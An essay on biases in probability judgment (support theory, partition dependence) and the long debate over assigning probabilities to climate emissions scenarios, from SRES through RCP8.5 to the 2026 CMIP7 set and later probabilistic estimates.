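Gigerenzer (1991) challenged psychologists' wider research programme of listing errors and explaining them by mental shortcuts. He argued that the rules of probability apply to frequencies, so a judgment about a single event does not violate them, and that many of the errors shrink or disappear when researchers ask about frequencies. Results from the heart attack question support the second point. Asking about "how many of the 100 participants" instead of a percentage cut the error rate from 65% to 25%. When respondents also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55, the rate fell to 11%.

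The first point depends on reading probability as frequency, and a bookmaker could still exploit someone who charged more for a ticket on "invasion and break" than for a ticket on "break". The success of frequency wording is harder to dismiss, but forecasters can't easily use it for a path that a country will take only once, because they can't count cases among a hundred imagined Canadas as they could among the hundred men in the survey.

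### What people overlook when a list leaves it out

Frequency wording also fails to prevent a related error. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that engineers use to sort a system's possible failures into branches. The full tree for their example, a car that fails to start, had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Respondents imagined 100 such failures and estimated how many belonged to each branch.

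Some respondents saw a pruned tree with three branches missing. They should have moved the failures from those branches to "all other problems". College students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% of failures to that branch. For one pruned tree, the figure should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14%, because students assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could still see. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for "all other problems" still rose only about half as much as it should have. Presenting one branch as two made its problems seem more important.

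Given these results, experts will probably assign too little probability to a "none of these" class in a list of paths, because they don't think of most of what belongs in it. The results also complicate the lesson from Canada. If people neglect whatever a list omits, some of the increase after a scenario exercise may correct an earlier oversight. The exercise does harm when the increase is larger than that correction requires. A total above 1 shows only that at least some of the probabilities are now too high.

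### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general account of such effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves, so that two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which measures how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is

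P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)].

If A₁ and A₂ are incompatible possibilities that together make up A, then naming them gives at least as much support as the broad description:

s(A) ≤ s(A₁ or A₂) = s(A₁) + s(A₂).

Suppose "Canada stays together" has a support of 6 and "Canada breaks up" has a support of 2. The judged probability of a break-up is 2/8, or 25%. If "Quebec leaves alone" has a support of 2 and "a wider break-up" has a support of 1, naming both raises the support for a break-up to 3 and its probability to 3/9, or 33%. Naming different ways of staying together would lower the probability of a break-up.

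The formula also explains totals above 100%. With only two descriptions, the probabilities always add up to 100%, here 75% and 25%. With three, a person who judges one future at a time lumps the other two together as "anything else", which has less support than the two have when described separately. If "anything else" has a support of 6 when she judges each kind of break-up, she gives Quebec's departure a probability of 2/8 (25%) and the wider break-up 1/7 (about 14%). With 75% for unity, the total is about 114%.

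Tversky and Koehler found this pattern in judgments about causes of death. One group of students put the probability that a person had died of natural causes at 58% on average. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave averages of 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. The gap was smaller, but still present, when students were asked about frequencies.

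Doctors made the same error. Some at Stanford read about a woman with abdominal pain and estimated the probability of two named diagnoses and of all other diagnoses. The other diagnoses received 50% when they were listed as one category and a total of 69% when the researchers named three of them. Other doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a patient with a heart attack, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. Their average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Thirty-two men who had experience planning searches for missing people also thought it more probable that a lost person had left the search area once they had considered five ways he could have done so.

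When a question mentions a possibility, respondents might reasonably take that as a hint that it is common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number has nothing to do with family size, but the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

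Unpacking can also have the opposite effect. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that naming atypical examples, such as less common fatal diseases followed by "any other disease", could make the whole class seem less probable. So a planner who illustrates a broad future with atypical scenarios may lead readers to underestimate its probability.

### The pull towards equal shares

The choice of classes can influence probabilities even when they add up to 1. Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 by asking about the same event in two ways. "Will Sunday be hotter than every other day next week?" suggests two possibilities, yes and no, and a starting guess of 1/2. "Will the hottest day of the week be Sunday?" suggests seven possibilities, one for each day, and a starting guess of 1/7. People who knew little about the weather gave higher probabilities when the wording suggested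 two classes.

Relevant information did not remove the effect. In another of their experiments, people read an excerpt from a job applicant's letter of recommendation and judged his chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the question suggested success or failure and 23% when it suggested a field of candidates. In a choice with real rewards, 23% of participants took a risky bet under the first kind of wording and 11% under the second.

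Fox and Robert Clemen then studied a method that decision analysts use, in which an expert sees a complete list of classes and gives a probability for each. In *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), they found that experts' answers are biased towards giving every class the same probability, whatever list the analyst presents. This effect is called partition dependence. They suspect people start from equal probabilities and adjust them too little. Knowledge of the subject reduced the bias, but specialists in decision analysis were still prone to it.

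A simple formula, similar to the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, makes the effect easier to see. For a list of n classes,

stated probability = w × best judgment + (1 − w) / n,

where w is the weight that a person gives to her own best judgment. Suppose w is 0.8 and her best judgment is that Canada has a 10% chance of breaking up. Offered only "breaks up" and "stays together", she gives a break-up 0.08 + 0.10 = 18%. If the analyst divides the break-up into three kinds, each kind adds an equal share of 0.05, and the total for a break-up rises to 0.08 + 0.15 = 23%.

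Replications suggest that the effect is real but smaller than the early experiments implied. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four of the 2003 studies with 603 Americans, whereas most of the original studies had compared groups of a few dozen. They again found the effect in two of the three questions asked under near-ignorance, in a further test where more classes should raise the answer, and in the question about the job applicant, though it was weaker. They found no consistent support for it in the third near-ignorance question or in the choice between bets. There is therefore better evidence that partitions affect people's stated judgments than that they affect their choices.

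### How well the remedies work

The easiest remedy is to make the probabilities add up to 1. The specialist who gave 75%, 40% and 25% can divide each figure by 1.4, which gives about 54%, 29% and 18%. These are coherent apart from rounding, but her probability of a break-up has still risen from 20% to 46%, although she has learned nothing about Canada. Dividing by the total preserves the ratios between the inflated figures, so it can't correct for one story having gained more than the others. It also doesn't reduce the pull towards equal shares, because the answers in the 18% and 23% examples already add up to 1.

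Forecasters can also learn before they begin that the probabilities of incompatible outcomes must not total more than 1. In a forecasting tournament that Tetlock later helped to run, some participants received scenario training, which encouraged them to consider more futures but warned them against breaking this rule. Others learned to look for reference classes and to average estimates from models, polls and experts. The second kind of training improved accuracy more.

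An analyst who suspects partition dependence can ask about the same event with several lists. If the answers agree, the choice of list probably matters little. If they differ, averaging them may not help, since the average of 18% and 23% is further from the forecaster's best judgment of 10% than 18% is. But the analyst can use the difference to estimate how much weight her answers give to equal shares. Dividing the break-up into three kinds raised its equal share by 25 percentage points, from 1/2 to 3/4, and her answer by 5 points, so the weight is 5/25, or 0.2. Equal shares therefore contributed 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.10 to her first answer, and removing that contribution gives (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 10%.

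The calculation recovers her judgment exactly only because the example assumes the weight stays the same from one list to the next. Real experts may remember their first answers and try to be consistent, which would hide the pull. The weight also seems to vary, since Ding and Feldman found a clear effect in some questions and no consistent effect in others. An analyst who estimates the weight on one question and applies it to another may correct too much and move a sound probability away from the expert's real opinion.

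## Emissions scenarios published without probabilities, 2000 to 2026

Scenario writers who distrust experts' probabilities can choose not to ask for any. Climate researchers have done this since 2000 with the emissions scenarios they feed into climate models. Each scenario describes how much greenhouse gas the world might release over the century. Researchers have published four generations of these scenarios without assigning probabilities to any of them.

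### Forty scenarios and no favourite

The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES, 2000) contains 40 scenarios. Its writing team began with four storylines about population, the economy, technology and the environment, and modellers turned each into a family of scenarios. In the A1 family, the world economy grows fast and poor countries catch up. In A2, the world is divided and its population grows fast. B1 describes a cooperative world that moves towards services and clean technology, and B2 describes one that relies on local solutions. The team split A1 into a fossil-fuelled group (A1FI), a mainly non-fossil group (A1T) and a balanced group (A1B). The terms of reference required the team to leave out new climate policies, including the emissions targets of the Kyoto Protocol.

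The IPCC told users that no scenario was the most likely, the central or the best guess. It chose four scenario families partly because an even number has no obvious middle, as it explained in its next assessment. The IPCC called each family's marker scenario "first among equals" because its scenario team had examined it most closely, not because it was more likely. How often a result appeared in the literature did not show how likely it was either. The IPCC pointed out that many studies had used an older scenario, IS92a, as their reference case, which may have made similar results common.

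The IPCC defended publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities by arguing that the system that determines emissions is so complex and poorly understood that accurate prediction is "virtually impossible". According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report of the US Climate Change Science Program, the IPCC team had also adopted the storyline method of Shell, whose planners usually avoided probabilities.

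Some of the team's wording still sounded like a statement about likelihood. In 2001 the IPCC called six illustrative scenarios, three from A1 and one from each of the other families, "equally plausible". The SRES organisers also called them "equally sound". They denied that this meant "equally likely", but *Global-Change Scenarios* notes that they gave no guidance on what it did mean.

### The dispute in *Nature*

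Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford University, objected in *Nature* in 2001 to publishing emissions scenarios without probabilities. According to the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), his side of the debate argues that if experts do not assign probabilities, decision-makers will inevitably do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling well-known biases. For example, a port authority deciding how high to build a sea wall has to judge how likely the higher possible sea levels are, and it knows less about emissions than the people who wrote the scenarios. Van Vuuren and Riahi (2014), in slides that set out both sides, frame the question as who makes the judgment and when.

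Users of the scenarios supplied their own weights. In July 2001, Wigley and Raper noted in *Science* that SRES gave no likelihoods, so they treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely when they projected future warming. Others counted scenarios or spread the probability evenly over the whole range of emissions.

The probabilities produced by equal weighting depend on how the scenario writers divided the possibilities. If each of the six illustrative scenarios gets the same weight, the A1 family has a probability of 50%, and A1FI, its fossil-fuelled scenario, has 17%. If each of the four families gets the same weight and shares it equally among its groups, A1 falls to 25% and A1FI to 8%, without any new evidence about fossil fuel use.

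Arnulf Grübler and Nebojša Nakićenović, who had both worked on SRES, replied in *Nature* that social futures don't have probabilities of the kind natural scientists use. A physicist can repeat a measurement and count the results, but future emissions depend on choices that people have not yet made, and a forecast may change those choices. Expert probabilities would then give a false impression of knowledge. Van Vuuren and Riahi quote in their slides the objection that such numbers dismiss uncertainty "in favor of spuriously constructed expert opinion".

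Lempert, Nakićenović and two colleagues (2004) develop the practical side of this argument in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They describe climate change as a case of deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know or cannot agree on the models, the probabilities or the values used to rank outcomes. They warn that elicited probabilities may describe the world badly, and that politicians will tend to believe whichever distribution suits the policies they already favour.

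Lempert and colleagues propose starting from the available policies. Analysts run each policy through thousands of simulated futures, find the ones in which it performs badly, and look for cheap ways to protect against them. They then work out how likely those futures would have to be for a different policy to be better. A government may find that the same policy is best at any probability it considers reasonable, and so not need an exact figure. Lempert and colleagues accept that this method also involves subjective choices, such as which models and policies to include. They recommend ordinary probabilities where science can define the problem well or where there are few ways to hedge.

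This answers Schneider's objection only for users with the means to test their plans this way. A small port authority with six sea-level projections and no modelling staff will probably still pick one or take the average.

### Whether human choice rules out probabilities

The argument from human choice includes the claim that probability requires repetition. That claim would also rule out probabilities for the climate's physical response, since there is only one Earth. The IPCC treated such probabilities as degrees of belief in *"Objective" and "Subjective" Probabilities*, part of its 2001 assessment, and emissions can have probabilities in that sense too.

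A better argument is that researchers know much less about societies than about physical systems. A reviewer, Robinson, questioned this contrast in a draft of *Global-Change Scenarios*. The reply was that scientists can predict the sunlight reaching 60° north 10,000 years from now to within 1%, and that no claim about society came to mind that anyone could make with similar confidence. But weaker knowledge can also be a reason to give wider probability ranges. Demographers and economists routinely publish probabilistic projections of population and growth. Forecasts of technological innovation have a poorer record, and a range that reflects that record may be too wide to be useful.

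Storylines also have vague boundaries. Nobody can say exactly where a divided world ends and a cooperative one begins, so it is unclear which futures a probability for A2 would cover. Emissions avoid this problem because an analyst can divide the possible levels in 2100 into intervals that cover the full range without overlapping, whichever storylines lead to them. Most SRES users took the emissions figures and paid little attention to the stories, which is why *Global-Change Scenarios* concludes that the SRES developers may have had a responsibility to say more about how likely those figures were. The report finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario's main output is a single quantity and weakest for complex narratives.

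The hardest problem arises when a forecast predicts the choices of the person using it. A government might consider high emissions unlikely because it expects countries to adopt strict climate policies, and then conclude that it does not need a strict policy itself. That decision undermines the forecast it relied on. *Global-Change Scenarios* describes this contradiction and argues that scenarios for people who set climate policy must include futures with little or no such policy.

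Conditional probabilities can remove the contradiction. Suppose high emissions have a probability of 10% if the major countries adopt a strict policy and 60% if they do not. Negotiators from those countries should compare 10% with 60% and need no probability for their own decision. The port authority cannot influence the talks, so it can treat their outcome like any other uncertain event. If it gives a strict policy a 50% chance, its probability for high emissions is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 60% = 35%. *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) gives conditional estimates within the SRES storylines.

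A published probability could change behaviour in ways that make it wrong. For global emissions, this would happen only if the scenarios strongly influenced their users and those users strongly influenced the world's emissions. Scenarios without probabilities can also alarm or reassure people, so withholding the probabilities doesn't avoid the problem.

### RCP8.5 as "business as usual"

In the early 2010s, researchers replaced the SRES scenarios with four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it produces by 2100. Its developers placed it at the high end of the published scenarios but also described it as a business-as-usual case. It was the only one of the four without a climate target, which made it the obvious choice for researchers comparing a world with climate policy to one without. Many studies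 of climate damage then presented RCP8.5 as what would happen if the world carried on as before.

RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy and a very large expansion of coal. A scenario can show what might happen without climate policy and still be an extreme case, so it was a mistake to treat RCP8.5 as a forecast just because it assumed no such policy.

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* in January 2020 that RCP8.5 required roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which looked less and less likely as clean energy became cheaper. They estimated that existing policies would lead to about 3°C of warming. They wanted researchers to label RCP8.5 an unlikely worst case, give more attention to moderate scenarios, and be open about how likely each scenario was.

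Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* later that year. They calculated that the world's total CO₂ emissions since 2005 were within 1% of those in RCP8.5, and that the scenario also best matched the emissions expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on uncertain emissions from land use, and that energy forecasts put fossil-fuel emissions well below RCP8.5. The match to past emissions is also weak evidence about the later part of the century, because the RCPs had hardly diverged by 2020.

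Other defenders pointed out that warming forests and soils may release more carbon than models assume, so CO₂ could reach very high concentrations with lower emissions than in RCP8.5. This is a good reason to study high levels of warming, but it does not make the coal boom more likely. RCP8.5 can be useful for studying such warming even if its emissions path is far-fetched.

In their letter *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis*, Lawrence, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Robert Lempert (2020) rejected both remedies in the title as a basis for assessing climate risk. Lempert and colleagues reason that an extreme scenario is valuable because it shows where a plan would fail. Health and safety regulators and national security planners routinely study severe dangers that they consider much less than 1% likely. This reasoning supports using RCP8.5 as a stress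 test, which Hausfather and Peters had not opposed, but it does not support treating RCP8.5 as "business as usual". Readers of a damage estimate need to know whether it represents a stress test or business as usual.

### The seven scenarios of 2026

The newest scenarios come from ScenarioMIP, the group that designs emissions scenarios for the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published the design in April, and the group released the emissions data on 1 September. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the seven scenarios through a simple climate model to estimate the warming since 1850–1900:

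| Scenario | What happens | Warming by 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| Medium | The policies of 2025 continue unchanged | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| High-to-low | High emissions to mid-century, then net-zero CO₂ by 2100 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium-low | Governments strengthen policy late and reach net-zero CO₂ by about 2100 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
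| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by a wider margin, then large-scale carbon removal lowers it | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

Central estimates of warming under the new scenarios run from 1.6 to 3.3°C, compared with 1.5 to 4.7°C for the previous generation, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Most of the change is at the high end. In the same climate model, the highest scenarios of the three earlier generations all reach between 4.6 and 4.9°C. Annual CO₂ emissions in 2100 are 55 billion tonnes in the new high scenario and about 126 billion in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The low end rose slightly because the rapid fall in emissions that begins in 2020 in the lowest SSP did not happen.

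The ranges in the table are probabilities for the climate's response to a given set of emissions. The scenarios have none, so the new set keeps the distinction that Grübler and Nakićenović drew between physical and social uncertainty. Users who want the overall chance of a given amount of warming have to assign their own probabilities to the scenarios. Hausfather puts the chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150 at about 25% in the medium scenario and 60% in the high one. A planner who considers only these two and gives the medium scenario 80% gets an overall chance of 32%, compared with 53% if the weights are reversed.

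Van Vuuren and colleagues consider other researchers' probabilistic projections of emissions valuable, but in 2026 they assign no probabilities to their own scenarios because, they observe, such projections depend on methodological choices and subjective judgments that many in the field don't share. They leave the likelihood of their scenarios to further research. Grübler and Nakićenović had instead argued that such probabilities made no sense.

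The designers also warn against treating the medium scenario as the most likely. It is a benchmark that shows where the policies of 2025 would lead if governments left them unchanged for the rest of the century. Hausfather expects policies to grow stronger, as they have over the past two decades, though he notes that they have weakened in the United States under Donald Trump. The name "medium" makes the warning easy to forget, and the set now has an odd number of scenarios, whereas the SRES team chose an even number to avoid having a middle one. Giving all seven scenarios equal weight is also a mistake. The scenarios' average warming in 2100 is about 2.3°C, well below the medium scenario's 2.9°C, because the designers built three of the seven around the temperature goals of the Paris Agreement.

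### "Implausible" as a probability without a number

Van Vuuren and colleagues call the emissions levels of SSP5-8.5 "implausible". They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood of occurring", so calling these levels implausible means judging their probability to be negligible. They do not say how low a probability must be to count as negligible.

Some low scenarios are implausible because they contradict known facts: emissions did not fall steeply from 2020. Scenarios at the top end are implausible only in the sense of being unlikely, because a coal boom could still begin. In the high scenario, the designers suppose that governments abandon climate policy and that renewable energy stops getting cheaper, perhaps because materials become scarce. They judge that emissions would stay far below the old maximum even then. Their reasons are the falling cost of renewables,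 the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends, all of which are evidence about likelihood.

The judgment applies to a level of emissions, which several paths could reach, so their combined probability has to be negligible. The designers also give a partial ranking. They expect people to consider the scenarios at the edges of the range less likely than those inside it, because they built the high scenario to be "as high as plausible" and the very low one to limit warming as far as is plausible.

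The missing threshold matters because different users can ignore different risks. A farmer choosing next year's crop can ignore a 1-in-200 chance of extreme warming late in the century, but the designer of a coastal nuclear plant may not be able to. Neither can tell from the word "implausible" whether the odds are 1 in 20 or 1 in 10,000. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility subjective and accept that the future may fall outside their range. Their judgment of plausibility also assumes that climate change does not damage the economy, an assumption that matters most for the high scenario.

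### The two sides of 2001 in hindsight

Schneider was right that users would assign their own probabilities to scenarios, and the history of RCP8.5 suggests that these could be badly wrong. Published probabilities might not have prevented this. *Global-Change Scenarios* mentions the risk that non-specialists would mistake an expert probability distribution for the true one. But a study that called RCP8.5 "business as usual" would have been harder to defend if the scenario's developers had given it a probability of, say, 5%.

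Grübler and Nakićenović were right that choices could change the outlook. Hausfather compares SSP5-8.5 with the path that current policies imply and finds a gap of about 1.7°C in 2100. He attributes around 0.7°C of it to progress in reducing emissions and the other 1.0°C to an old high-end baseline that was never particularly likely. On these figures, a more realistic forecast for a world without that progress would have been about 3.6°C of warming.

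The 0.7°C reflects policies and investments that experts in 2000 would have struggled to foresee, although they could have revised their probabilities as evidence came in. The 1.0°C counts against withholding probabilities, because judging likelihood could have corrected that error from the start. But the split is a rough estimate that one of the 2020 critics made with hindsight, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the progress. The SRES and RCP8.5 teams left no figures showing how likely they thought their highest scenarios were at the time.

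## Attempts to put probabilities on the emissions scenarios

Several research groups have estimated the probabilities that the scenario teams left out. They questioned experts, ran economic models many times, or reasoned from climate policies and carbon prices.

All the groups faced the problem of what such a probability refers to. A scenario gives an exact emissions figure for every year, and the chance that the world will match every figure is practically zero. So a probability for SSP5-8.5, in which annual CO₂ emissions reach about 126 billion tonnes in 2100, has to cover a set of similar futures. The groups defined this set differently, and some did not define it.

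### Comparing emission ranges two at a time

Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019), in *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely*, asked experts about ranges of emissions instead of scenarios. They divided the possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges and showed each expert all 15 pairs. For each pair, the expert used a slider to split a bar in proportion to how likely they thought the two ranges were. A split of 60 to 40 meant that the expert judged one range to be 1.5 times as likely as the other.

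The probabilities in Tetlock's exercises added up to more than 1, which can't happen here because experts give only ratios. But the ratios can contradict one another. Suppose an expert considers range A twice as likely as B, B twice as likely as C, and A only three times as likely as C, although the first two answers imply four times. The method takes the geometric mean of each range's ratios to all three ranges, counting its ratio to itself as 1. This gives 1.82 for A, 1 for B and 0.55 for C. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 54%, 30% and 16%. This makes A 3.3 times as likely as C, which is between the expert's direct answer of 3 and the implied 4.

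Ho and colleagues analysed answers from 66 experts at three meetings in 2016 and 2017. The experts had to assume that climate policy would be mild at best. Half of them had a median estimate below about 58 billion tonnes of CO₂ a year in 2100. Only three had a median between 104 and 115 billion tonnes, the range that models had produced for the SSP5 storyline, and none had a higher median. So no expert thought emissions had an even chance of reaching the SSP5-8.5 level of 126 billion tonnes. The medians do not show how likely the experts considered that level, because someone with a median of 58 billion tonnes may still give it a probability of 1% or 10%.

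The method was meant to avoid partition dependence, the tendency to give every class equal probability. Ho and colleagues gave three groups of experts ranges of different widths and found no significant difference between the groups' medians. But each group had only about 13 members, and the members' individual medians varied widely. Widening the central ranges and narrowing the outer ones would also mainly affect the spread of an expert's distribution, which comparing medians can miss.

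The weakest assumption is that these experts offer an independent view of the scenarios. In the two larger surveys, most of those who described their background had worked on the SSPs. The first two surveys also showed a chart of SSP emissions next to the questions. Leaving the chart out of the third made no clear difference, but many participants would have known the figures anyway. Some experts declined to take part because they objected to assigning probabilities to scenarios, so the sample leaves out part of the disagreement in the field.

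### Fitting a model to two centuries of data

Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions*, built a model of the world economy simple enough to run millions of times. It links population, economic output and four energy technologies: one pre-industrial, one resembling coal, one resembling oil and gas, and one carbon-free, which represents renewables and nuclear power. They fitted the model to records from 1820 to 2019 and to expert assessments of future population, economic growth and emissions. They rejected runs in which fossil fuel use exceeded the amount they assumed was available, or in which coal's share of the world's energy in 2019 fell outside the range of 20% to 30%.

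The model's median estimate of total emissions from 2020 to 2100 is 2,200 billion tonnes of CO₂, with a 90% range of 1,500 to 3,000 billion. Higher estimates of fossil fuel resources raise the top of the range to 3,400 billion. SSP5-8.5 lies well outside the model's distributions because it combines very fast growth with a huge expansion of coal. SSP3-7.0, the next highest scenario, also lies well outside them. It has slower growth, but its population is large and fossil fuels remain dominant.

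Srikrishnan and colleagues calculated this distribution on the assumption that no country adds to its present climate policies, though they put the chance of policies staying the same until 2100 at nearly zero.

The weakest assumption is that the world will not go back to older technologies. The model cannot represent a country that replaces its nuclear plants with coal, or a general revival of coal after a long decline. Its near-zero probability for SSP5-8.5 is partly a result of this limitation, much as some of the zeros in the French nuclear study came from the computer and not from the experts.

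Srikrishnan and colleagues tested the model by giving it only the data up to 1899 and projecting emissions to 2019. The ranges after 1950 were too wide, which suggests that the model was underconfident. But the model did not reproduce the rapid rise in emissions that began around 2000, and a high-emission future would require a surge of that kind. Fitting the model only to the years since 1950 leaves out earlier depressions and leads to higher projected growth and emissions.

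### Counting runs from several models

Huard, Fyke and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Likelihood of GHG Concentration Scenarios*, used runs from existing economic models. Modellers draw uncertain inputs for these runs, such as economic growth, at random, and treat emissions levels that occur more often as more likely. The climate experiments specify the concentration of CO₂ in the air rather than emissions, so Huard and colleagues took the emissions that climate models had found to be compatible with each scenario's concentrations and compared them with the emissions in the economic models.

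In a simplified example, 100 of a model's 1,000 runs stay close to one scenario and 10 stay close to another. Under that model, the first scenario is ten times as likely as the second.

In the preprint *Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios from probabilistic IAM simulations*, Huard and colleagues applied the method to five sets of runs from four economic models. The results suggest that SSP5-8.5 is unlikely in the second half of the century, but differ on which scenario is most likely.

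The method assumes that how often an outcome occurs in a model's runs indicates how likely it is in the world, but the frequencies depend on the ranges that modellers choose for their inputs, and each team chose its own. The models also cover different sources of emissions, and the five sets of runs come from four models, so at least two sets share a model. Huard and colleagues warn that these problems limit the use of their results, and they call for a joint experiment in which several teams run their models under common rules.

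### Judging what governments will do

A planner who has to decide how high to build a dyke needs a probability that allows for changes in policy. Venmans and Carr (2022), in *The unconditional probability distribution of future emissions and temperatures*, tried to provide one. They reviewed a dozen estimates of where current policies would lead and found that most implied warming of 2.2 to 3°C by 2100. Estimates that assumed governments would keep all their pledges mostly came to about 2°C. Venmans and Carr gave 70% of the probability to the three scenarios that span these outcomes, and 15% each to lower and higher emissions:

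| Scenario | Median warming by 2100 | Central weight | Optimistic and pessimistic weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | 1.4°C | 15% | 20% and 10% |
| SSP1-2.6 | 1.8°C | 25% | 25% and 25% |
| SSP4-3.4 | 2.25°C | 25% | 25% and 25% |
| SSP2-4.5 | 2.7°C | 20% | 20% and 20% |
| SSP4-6.0 | 3.2°C | 10% | 7% and 12% |
| SSP3-7.0 | 3.6°C | 4% | 2% and 6% |
| SSP5-8.5 | 4.4°C | 1% | 1% and 2% |

They considered the top three scenarios unlikely because renewables have become so cheap that they would probably keep spreading even if governments dropped their climate policies. But they didn't want to assign them a probability much below 15%, because experts in 1940 would have been poor at forecasting today's society, and countries may abandon commitments that prove expensive, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol.

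For the highest emissions, they drew on a 2021 survey of ten experts by Resources for the Future (RFF), an American research institute. RFF gave more weight to experts who did well on questions with known answers. In the experts' combined distribution, emissions slightly above SSP3-7.0 had only a 1% chance. Emissions in SSP5-8.5 are far higher, so on this evidence even a 1% weight for that scenario is generous.

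Venmans and Carr multiplied each scenario's weight by the IPCC's distribution of warming for that scenario and added the results. For the last two decades of the century, they found a 39% chance of warming below 2°C, 44% for 2 to 3°C, and 17% for more than 3°C. The chance of more than 3°C is 13% with the optimistic weights, 21% with the pessimistic ones, and 26% with a further set that treats all the scenarios except the top two as equally likely. The choice of weights matters much less for the middle of the century, when the chance of exceeding 2°C stays between 30 and 37%.

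The weights are the weak point. Venmans and Carr chose round numbers after reading the literature, and no formula leads from the evidence to 15% rather than 10% or 20%. They present the weights as a best guess to update, and offer a spreadsheet in which users can enter their own.

### The maximum-entropy rule

Maximum entropy replaces this kind of judgment with a rule. It chooses one distribution when the available information fits many. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability over the possible outcomes:

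H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Suppose warming will be 2, 3 or 4°C and the only other information is that its mean is 2.7°C. If 4°C has probability p, then 3°C has probability 0.7 − 2p and 2°C has probability 0.3 + p, so p can be anything from 0 to 0.35. When p is 0, the probabilities of 2, 3 and 4°C are 0.30, 0.70 and 0, with an entropy of 0.61. When p is 0.35, they are 0.65, 0 and 0.35, with an entropy of 0.65. Entropy is highest, at 1.03, when the probabilities are about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20, each about 0.63 times the one before.

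Supporters call this the least committal choice because it rules out no outcome and favours some outcomes over others only as far as the mean requires. If the mean were unknown, the rule would give each outcome one third. Like equal weighting, the rule depends on which outcomes are listed. If 5°C joins the list and the mean stays at 2.7°C, the weights become 0.55, 0.26, 0.13 and 0.06. The probability of 2°C rises without any new evidence about it.

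Gay-García and Estrada also base a method for climate scenarios on maximum entropy in *Objective probabilities about future climate are a matter of opinion*, but they don't claim that it removes judgment. They consider the true probabilities unknowable and look for probabilities that best match current knowledge and expert opinion. The three-outcome example also requires judgment, because someone has to supply the 2.7°C.

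### From carbon prices to probabilities

Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, take the required mean from carbon prices, which they treat as a measure of how hard governments try to cut emissions. Their earlier white paper, *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025), sets out the procedure.

They estimate the average price that governments effectively charge for emissions today, counting the many that carry no price, and make it the mean of a distribution over possible prices. Maximum entropy then gives a curve that falls steadily from a price of zero, as the weights in the example fell from 2 to 4°C. Prices near zero are the most likely, but this follows from the maximum entropy rule and not from evidence about governments.

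Rebonato and colleagues also tried a method based on economists' opinions. They started from 5,905 published estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm caused by one more tonne of emissions, which in theory equals the ideal carbon tax. The estimates ranged from minus $770 to $110 million per tonne. They dropped the negative estimates, gave full weight to those that would cost the world no more than it spends on health care, and gave no weight to those that would cost more than its entire income, which left an average of about $157. Because governments have ignored economists' advice for decades, the researchers then shifted the distribution down until its average matched prices of $30, $50 or $70.

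Finally, they converted each price into a speed of cutting emissions and ran a climate and economic model for each speed. The 2026 article reports a median warming of 2.8 to 2.9°C by 2100 and a roughly 35 to 40% probability of more than 3°C. It calls SSP5-8.5 a low-probability risk that stress tests should still include.

The two methods give similar temperatures, which Rebonato and colleagues take as a sign that the results are robust. But both methods use the same average price, the same conversion from prices to speeds and the same model, so their agreement shows that the shape of the price distribution matters little once its average is fixed. Changing the average altered the results more. The white paper's notes also contradict each other on whether the economists' figures are per tonne of carbon or per tonne of CO₂, which differ by a factor of about 3.7.

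The weakest assumption is that today's carbon price indicates how fast emissions will fall over the rest of the century. Emissions trading covers only about a fifth of the world's emissions, and governments also use subsidies and regulations. Venmans and Carr note that renewables now outcompete coal in some countries without any policy, so emissions could fall even where the carbon price is zero.

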